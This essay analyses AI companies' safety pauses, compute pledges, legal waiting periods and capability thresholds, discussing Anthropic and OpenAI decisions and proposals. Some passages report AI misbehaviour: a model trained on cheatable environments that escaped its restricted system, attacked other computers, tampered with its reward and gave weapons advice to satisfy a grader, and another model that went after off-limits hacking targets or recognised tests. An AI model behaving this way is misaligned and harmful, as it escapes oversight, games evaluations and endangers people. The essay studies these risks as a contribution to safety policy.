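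On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted this and that the company would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough. Smaller research projects continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Mathur reports that it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. That is a large transfer compared with the 373 full-time safety staff that the LinkedIn search described earlier found at four leading companies combined. But many of the people Anthropic moved will work on security rather than alignment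 research.

Much of the planned work also concerns security. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and begun replacing outside software with its own. For alignment, it is improving its training environments and pretraining data. It also assesses whether a major new algorithm would make models less safe or harder to monitor before using it in training. It makes sense to do this before pretraining, because a company that finds the problem later may have to repeat its most expensive stage of training.

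Under the earlier formula, six more weeks would increase safety progress by about 6% if a dangerous model were 24 months away, and by about 17% if it were nine months away. These figures exclude the effect of the extra staff, which could be larger, and apply only if no rival builds the dangerous model first.

Anthropic separately postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited internal use of one model while it continued testing. Amodei described the delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Customers still got new models that autumn. Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with improvements in coding and reasoning, three weeks before the essay.

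### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also said that when it trains a model more capable than its previous ones, it would try waiting 14 days before using that model to help build a more powerful one. The wait applies to capabilities research but not safety work, so the safety team can use the model immediately. Amodei proposes a law requiring a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

The wait would probably slow Anthropic very little. Suppose a company finishes a new model every ten weeks, and each one lets its capabilities researchers work 20% faster than the last. Using the older model for two of those ten weeks would reduce their output by only about 3%. The main benefit is that researchers can look for signs of deception or sabotage before the new model writes any code that could affect its successor.

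Two weeks is long enough for many automated tests but may be too short for faults that take people longer to understand. After investigating the July incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Waiting gives testers time to run the tests they already have, but it helps much less when nobody has thought of the right test.

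### How the two rivals treated each other's pauses

The two companies shared information, but neither paused because the other had promised to. OpenAI's disclosure of its July incident prompted Anthropic to run its own investigation, which found the problems that led to its summer pause. OpenAI also shared details that Anthropic used to build simulations. This was a little like Alaga and Schuett's proposal, in which developers stop similar work when they learn of another's failure, but each company chose its own limits and had no duty to wait for the other.

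Competition continued during the pauses. OpenAI released Astra when Anthropic had just restarted most of its reinforcement learning and still had some environments on hold. OpenAI's September halt was too short for a rival to gain much. Anthropic's November delay carries more competitive risk, because Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If another developer releases a much stronger model before January, Anthropic will have a commercial reason to decide that its safeguards are ready.

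### Criticism of the pauses

Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) in September welcomed the new controls and pauses, and some said more was needed. The pauses were brief. OpenAI needed a second one within weeks of ending the first, which suggests the first ended before its safeguards were reliable. However, the second incident gave engineers information they could hardly have obtained by waiting. A longer pause in August might have exposed the faulty automatic stop, but only if somebody had thought to test it under realistic conditions.

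A company that sets its own conditions can also lower them, or word them so that it is sure to meet them, as with "satisfied with progress". In his November essay, Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line Mowshowitz calls conclusive. Mowshowitz approves of many of Anthropic's measures but doubts that reports and tests will restrain a company unless someone outside it judges whether they are good enough.

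Some critics suspect the pauses serve the companies' business interests. After OpenAI's August announcement, one commenter suggested the company wanted an excuse for disappointing its investors. OpenAI's conduct doesn't support this very well, since it restarted its largest run within weeks and went ahead with Astra's release.

The suspicion is harder to dismiss in Anthropic's case, though a commercially useful pause can still make a model safer. The company had raised $81 billion in a record share sale on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise could have had other causes, but it suggests that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. A reputation for caution may also help the company to hire and to sell, which Amodei openly counts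 on when he says that responsible practices attract good candidates.

### What the extra time produced

OpenAI reported much better safety results for Astra than for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. In one evaluation, researchers gave each model extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting but off-limits targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol.

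These results cannot be credited to the August pause. OpenAI attributes Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed pretraining and so must have begun much earlier. To isolate the pause's effect, OpenAI would have had to compare Astra with a version trained without the pause. Astra also tends to recognise tests, which is another reason to treat the results with caution.

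Anthropic published an experiment that gives more evidence about what causes bad behaviour. Its researchers trained a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its restricted system and attacked other computers. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly.

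The experiment supports the decision to stop and repair faulty environments, since training on enough of them can produce dangerous behaviour. But Anthropic did not say that its researchers needed the pause to do the experiment, and they could have run it while other training continued. The pauses most clearly produced isolated networks, better monitors and corrected environments. These repairs to training systems make a company's operations more careful, which is only one of the ways Amodei wanted to use extra time. There is much less evidence that a few weeks advanced the harder work of finding out whether a model is aligned.

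### Staff, compute and the missing measurements

Anthropic reported how many people it moved, but neither it nor OpenAI reported giving its alignment researchers a larger share of compute during a pause. OpenAI's new monitoring uses more compute, but not for alignment research.

Anthropic's delay could free many chips. Suppose pretraining would have taken 30% of a company's research compute, while safety research gets 6%. If the company gives all the freed chips to safety, safety's share rises to 36%. If it gives them to smaller capabilities experiments, safety stays at 6%, and the company starts pretraining in January with better-tested ideas, which could make up some of the lost time. An outsider who knew only the new start date could not tell how the company had used the chips.

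The length of the delay is also uncertain, because Anthropic measures it against its own plan to begin training in November, and companies often miss their plans for ordinary reasons. Outsiders also cannot tell how long the transferred staff will stay in safety work, or what would have happened to the safeguards if the same people had moved without delaying training.

METR has shown that outsiders with enough access can measure some of a company's AI progress. Using internal data and staff interviews, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that pace, a company that delays six weeks gives up as much progress as it would have in 12 weeks a year earlier, but its safety staff still gain only six weeks.

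A second estimate after January could help show whether the delay slowed capabilities at all. To judge the delay's value for safety, METR would also need to know how the company divided its compute and to test the new safeguards itself. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, as Amodei promised in September, but Mowshowitz thinks they have less than the employee-like access Amodei offered, partly because the company wants to protect its trade secrets.

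## How the two commitments compare and how they can be combined

A company gives up something it could sell whether it promises its safety team a fifth of its chips or promises to stop training for six months. The promises differ in who else bears a loss and in how soon anyone would notice if the company broke them.

| | Compute pledge | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | A steady loss of sales or research speed | Some or all of its lead, and later products |
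| Cost to everyone else | Less service, or slightly later models | Later benefits for as long as the pause lasts |
| Ease of checking | Hard without the company's job records | Easier for a full halt of large training runs, hard for a postponed start or for small-scale research |
| Ease of quiet abandonment | High, since managers can refuse one request at a time | Low during a full halt, higher before it begins |

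A large pledge can delay a company as much as a short pause. In the earlier example, a company raised safety's share of its research compute from 6% to 24% and reached the dangerous model after about 28 months instead of 24. A four-month pause would have caused the same delay. But the pledge also gave the safety team four times as many chips, while a pause gives the team no extra chips unless the company hands over the machines it has stopped using.

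Almost the only evidence of how far a real pause sets a developer back comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI has said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic listed the delay to its next model among the risks in its share prospectus, which warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Both companies benefit from appearing to make sacrifices, although a company has less reason to exaggerate them to prospective shareholders.

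### The cost of delay

A pause delays the benefits of safe AI. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, some people would die during the pause of diseases it could have cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this trade-off in 2026 from the standpoint of people now alive. As Carlsmith summarises it, Bostrom assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives, and looks for the timing that maximises their quality-adjusted life expectancy. He concludes that even a perfectly run slowdown should last a few years at most, starting when developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

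A simplified version of the calculation shows where such a limit comes from. Let p be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers build it now, and q the chance if they build it a year later. Let m be the chance of dying from something else during that year. If safe superintelligence would remove the other risks, waiting a year is better when

(1 − m)(1 − q) > 1 − p

which is the same as

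p − q > m(1 − q)

So AI risk has to fall over the year by more than the background risk, m, multiplied by the chance that superintelligence turns out well. Carlsmith's figures for m, given earlier, are 0.75% for an average person (about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people) and 0.1% for humanity as a whole (roughly 10% over a century). The table shows how many percentage points AI risk would have to fall to justify waiting one more year.

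| AI risk if developers build now | Needed for an average person now alive | Needed for humanity as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Carlsmith's range of roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year covers most of these cases. The yearly reduction in risk needed to justify waiting is smaller when AI is more dangerous, because somebody who dies while waiting would probably not have survived superintelligence anyway. But a high risk doesn't justify a long pause if it isn't falling. Bostrom's conclusion holds even for a starting risk of 99%, because it depends on how fast the risk falls.

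Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The first year cuts it by 5 points, the second by 3.75, and the eighth by only 0.67. The average person alive today should want to wait seven years, when the risk is 2.7%. Someone with a 5% chance of dying each year, perhaps because of old age, should want to wait only one year. For humanity as a whole, waiting is worthwhile for 14 years.

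Carlsmith's reply to Bostrom is mainly about that last figure. He calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when their existence is at stake, and he also questions Bostrom's account of present people's interests. If future generations count heavily, the 0.1% figure matters more than the 0.75%. Carlsmith thinks the early years of a pause would easily meet even the 0.75% threshold, because researchers would do the easiest and most valuable safety work first. He expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for several years.

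He also warns advocates of a pause against ignoring the rate of progress. If the risk from AI is only 1%, a pause can remove at most one percentage point in total. Removing all of it would justify waiting at most about 16 months for an average person and ten years for humanity.

The background risks could also change, rising if existing AI helps people build biological weapons and falling if it improves medicine. Waiting adds less risk than the calculation implies if other dangers would persist for years after superintelligence arrives, because the calculation assumes that superintelligence removes them all at once.

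A compute pledge could make a pause shorter and more useful by making the risk fall faster, though only if chips are what limits safety research. If a larger share of chips let the safety team remove half of the remaining risk each year instead of a quarter, an average person should want to wait four years instead of seven, and humanity should want to wait seven instead of 14. The risk remaining at the end of the pause would also be lower.

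### Checking and quiet abandonment

OpenAI's pledge could fail unnoticed because each refused request for chips looked like an ordinary budget decision. Restarting a huge training run during a full halt is much harder to hide, because it needs a large share of the company's machines and many employees would know about it.

Anthropic's November delay lacks this advantage. Nobody outside the company saw the original plan to start pretraining in November, as Tech Trenches notes, and nobody will see the new start date in January. The prospectus gives some reassurance, since misleading investors carries a legal risk. Still, a short postponement by one company is about as hard to check as a pledge of compute. Anthropic could make delays easier to check by giving an auditor its training schedule before announcing them.

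A promise to pause is most vulnerable before it takes effect, because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy instead relies heavily on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic made this change openly, so the public could at least object.

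A company that pauses alone can delay the first dangerous model by no more than its lead over rivals. If it has promised a six-month pause but is only two months ahead, the pause delays that model by two months and leaves the company four months behind. As the lead shrinks, the same pause produces a shorter delay and leaves the company further behind.

But the exception cancels the promise in close races, where companies are most tempted to cut corners. If three companies are within two months of one another and each has the same exception, none has to stop, even if all three would be willing to stop together. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June 2026 that a pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. It offered arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Tech Trenches called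 this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. That is a fair description of a promise that depends on unanimous consent, but it is too cynical if governments can make every domestic company comply.

When a rival is close, a compute pledge is easier to keep than a pause. With 24% of its research compute on safety, the company in the earlier example works at about 85% of its former speed. If it starts two months ahead of a rival that doesn't slow down, it keeps some lead for about 13 months. Because the lead shrinks only a little each month, the company is under less pressure to renounce the pledge outright. Executives who wanted the chips back would find it easier to let safety's share decline.

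### Conditional pauses

Supporters of a conditional pause, which begins only when a model crosses a stated threshold, prefer it to an immediate stop for several reasons. Researchers would have stronger models to study when the pause came, and fewer people would object to a rule against building something that tests had found dangerous. Clearer evidence of danger might make a longer pause acceptable. Governments could also pass such a rule sooner, because no company would have to give up what it is already doing.

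A pause gives safety teams time. It may also get them more compute, even if the commitment doesn't set a share for safety, because a company that can't resume until it has better safeguards has a commercial reason to put chips and people into building them. This works only if the condition for resuming requires real progress. OpenAI's framework is weak here because it requires the company only to specify safeguards.

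An unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to manipulate than one triggered by a test result. A company can train a model to do well on a known test or dispute whether the result crossed the threshold, so the weak point of a conditional pause is whoever writes and marks the test. A company should settle the test and the examiner well in advance, because it would find it hard to choose a strict threshold once its own model was close to crossing it.

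Carlsmith would repeat the condition at each new level of capability, but he would let officials adjust the standard if projects outside the agreement were catching up. Otherwise, holding careful developers to a very strict standard might leave careless ones to take the next step. That may be sensible, but it brings back the problem with Anthropic's exception. Developers could lobby for lower standards by pointing to a rival, whether or not the rival was close.

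### Stopping when AI speeds up research

Most thresholds concern what a model could do to the outside world, such as helping someone build a weapon. In a rough research note for Forethought, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) proposed one based on AI's effect on a company's own research. He considered AI to be among the most dangerous kinds possible if it tripled the pace of software progress compared with 2020–23. To leave a margin, he wanted a company to pause when the pace had doubled, unless it already had strong protections.

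The company would measure its software progress every two months. If the compute needed for a given result used to halve every year, the company would have to pause once it fell eightfold in 18 months, which is three years' progress in half the time. The acceleration would also have to be plausibly due to AI, which the company could check with staff surveys and randomised trials. Progress might jump from its normal rate to three times that rate too quickly for these measurements to catch, so Davidson added a test of whether AI could do perhaps ten research tasks on its own.

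To continue, the company would need security good enough to keep out a hostile state, and monitoring that could stop a misaligned model from corrupting its successors. A responsible outside organisation would have to approve any decision to advance capabilities rapidly. Davidson also suggested a form of compute pledge, under which AI systems used inside the company would spend more than twice as much compute on alignment as on capabilities, not counting training or service to customers. He was less sure of this than of any other measure, partly because the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart.

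His proposal combines the two commitments more fully than most, but the company could drop the compute rule if it risked falling behind a less cautious rival that spent a smaller share on alignment. Davidson made a similar exception to his proposed limit on the speed of development. In a close race, each company could decide that the other was less cautious and use the exception.

The measurement is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate corresponds to 4.6 months. Using the central figure, progress had become 1.7 times as fast, but the range allows for anything from 1.1 to 3 times, so the same data could fall well short of the trigger or far beyond it. A company's internal measurements should be better than these.

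METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier doesn't settle whether the company has crossed Davidson's threshold either. The estimate compares one recent year with another and concerns the models' ability to do well-specified tasks, which also depends on how much compute the company uses. But the estimated speedup is close enough to the threshold that Anthropic ought to be able to say whether it has crossed it.

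### Chips and staff during a pause

Pausing capabilities work frees researchers and compute. Some safety researchers would want a paused company to be able to put more than half its compute into safety and move more than half its capabilities researchers to useful safety projects. They would want this shift to begin before the pause. As the company approached the threshold, it would raise safety work above 10% and plan every day for a possible pause, because jumping from 2% to 50% overnight would waste a lot of effort.

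Raising safety's share of research compute from 6% to 50% gives the team about eight times as many chips. In the simple formula used earlier, with a compute exponent of 0.3, the team then works 1.9 times as fast, so a six-month pause yields about 11 months of safety work at the old rate. An exponent of 0.1 yields about 7 months, and 0.7 yields about 26. These figures leave out the transferred staff, who would probably raise the total once they had learned the work.

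A pause is the best time for a company to keep a compute pledge, because the only better use for the chips that would have trained the next model is serving customers. The company would therefore give up much less under a pledge written for pauses than by pledging the same share in normal times. Such a pledge would also show whether a pause was genuine, because a company that had visibly moved half its chips and half its capabilities staff to safety could hardly be continuing its previous work under another name.

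Critics doubt that a frontier company is the right place for safety research during a pause. Its culture rewards building stronger models, and its staff would become very rich if it resumed building them. They might relabel that work as safety research, or leave for a start-up that hadn't paused. But the company's researchers also know the newest models best and have months of experience that outsiders lack. Six months is probably too short to build a new field elsewhere, so a short pause has to rely on these researchers despite their incentives. A longer pause would give outsiders time to obtain models of similar strength and study them independently, so much of the work could move outside the company.

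### Plans for different leads

How long a pause lasts depends on who is willing to support it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, describes four levels of support. In plan A, a strong international agreement allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years. In plan B, the American government helps its companies build a longer lead, leaving one to three years for safety. In plan C, the government doesn't help, and the leading company uses much of its own lead of a few months for safety. In plan D, the company hardly slows down at all, and a few dozen concerned employees or fewer have about 3% of the compute.

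Plans A to C are pauses or slowdowns of decreasing length, while plan D is close to a very small compute pledge. With so little time, the choice of experiments matters a great deal, and the team in plan D would have to concentrate on work that used few enough resources for a reluctant company to accept. Sorting the plans this way also gives safety researchers a reason to prepare for more than one case. They could design safeguards that need only 3% of the compute while planning how to use a year if a government provided one.

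A company's willingness to give up its lead is hard to know in advance, which limits the value of such plans. An executive may sincerely intend to follow plan C while the company is nine months ahead, then do no better than plan D when the lead has shrunk to one month. Anthropic's February revision moved in this direction, although the company later delayed a model when no rule required it to.

### A waiting period set by law

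Amodei's November proposals would impose some of these choices on every American frontier company. One is a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It would require a wait like Anthropic's 14-day one, but starting at 60 to 90 days, after each significantly more capable model. A government agency could lengthen the wait considerably, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to Amodei. The law would probably make narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work.

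This pause stops only one use of one model, and it repeats with each generation. During the wait, safety researchers may use the company's best model, but capabilities researchers may not. This resembles a compute pledge, except that the law reserves a better model for the safety team without specifying how many chips the team gets. A company could therefore obey the law and still give its safety team too few chips to run the new model much.

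Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because the wait slows research more when each model would speed it up more. In the earlier example, a company finishes a model every ten weeks, and each model makes capabilities research 20% faster. A 60-day wait would reduce the researchers' output by about 14%, and a 90-day wait by about 21%. If each model doubled the speed of research, the reductions would be 43% and 57%. Anthropic's 14-day wait would reduce output by only 3% if each model made research 20% faster. Anthropic may lengthen this wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

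In the milder case, American companies would lose roughly two months of progress a year, if progress follows researchers' output. The AI Futures Project puts their lead over China at four to eight months. So without an international agreement, the law might erase that lead within a few years, or sooner if AI was speeding up research a great deal.

Amodei also wants an agency to set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements that go with them. The agency could block the training or use of a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the danger wasn't imminent. He prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute, which becomes weaker as algorithms improve. However, officials can't properly measure a model's abilities until it has been at least partly trained, so they would have to predict those abilities before training started or keep testing during it.

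The weakest part of the waiting period is probably the line between safety and capabilities work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself in the voluntary version. A legal version with evaluators inside the company would be better, but the evaluators would have to judge projects that advance both. Companies might also avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, none "significantly more capable" than the last. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait.

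Whether the thresholds work depends on who enforces them. Mowshowitz doubts that reports and tests alone will restrain companies. He points out that Anthropic already keeps a compliance framework for a California law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for regulators and another to work by. Hot Air objects that the outside evaluators are too close to Anthropic to be independent. Amodei would allow government staff to do the evaluations, which would address this objection if the government could recruit enough experts.

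Congress may be more receptive to AI legislation than before. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that such legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and their leaders have called for a bill. President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could still veto it.

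### Limits that move with safeguards

On the same day that Amodei published his proposals, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out a different plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before its model crosses each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing.

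This is a conditional pause with many possible stopping points, and it includes less of the compute pledge than Davidson's plan. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards work, however many chips it had devoted to them. The first limit would depend on whether the developer can reliably monitor its model, which OpenAI has found harder as models become more capable. A company that expected to reach the limit soon would have good reason to spend more on monitoring research now.

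OpenAI proposes to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers can measure perplexity during training with little extra compute, so it could give an earlier warning than tests on a finished model.

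Comparing companies is harder. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, but one company divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first model has a perplexity of 8, the second has about 13.5. Measuring per character would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

Perplexity also misses some of the most important improvements. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that it does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking or research without lowering its perplexity enough to trigger the limit. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which would have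 to detect such a model. The figures it has published so far come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check.

Altman and Brockman say that common standards would let a cautious company stop without losing ground to its rivals. That is true only if the rivals stop too, and OpenAI's post leaves open who would enforce the limits, how they would do it, and what role governments would have. Amodei's agency could enforce them in the United States, using whatever measures the companies agreed on, but it would have no power over a Chinese developer.
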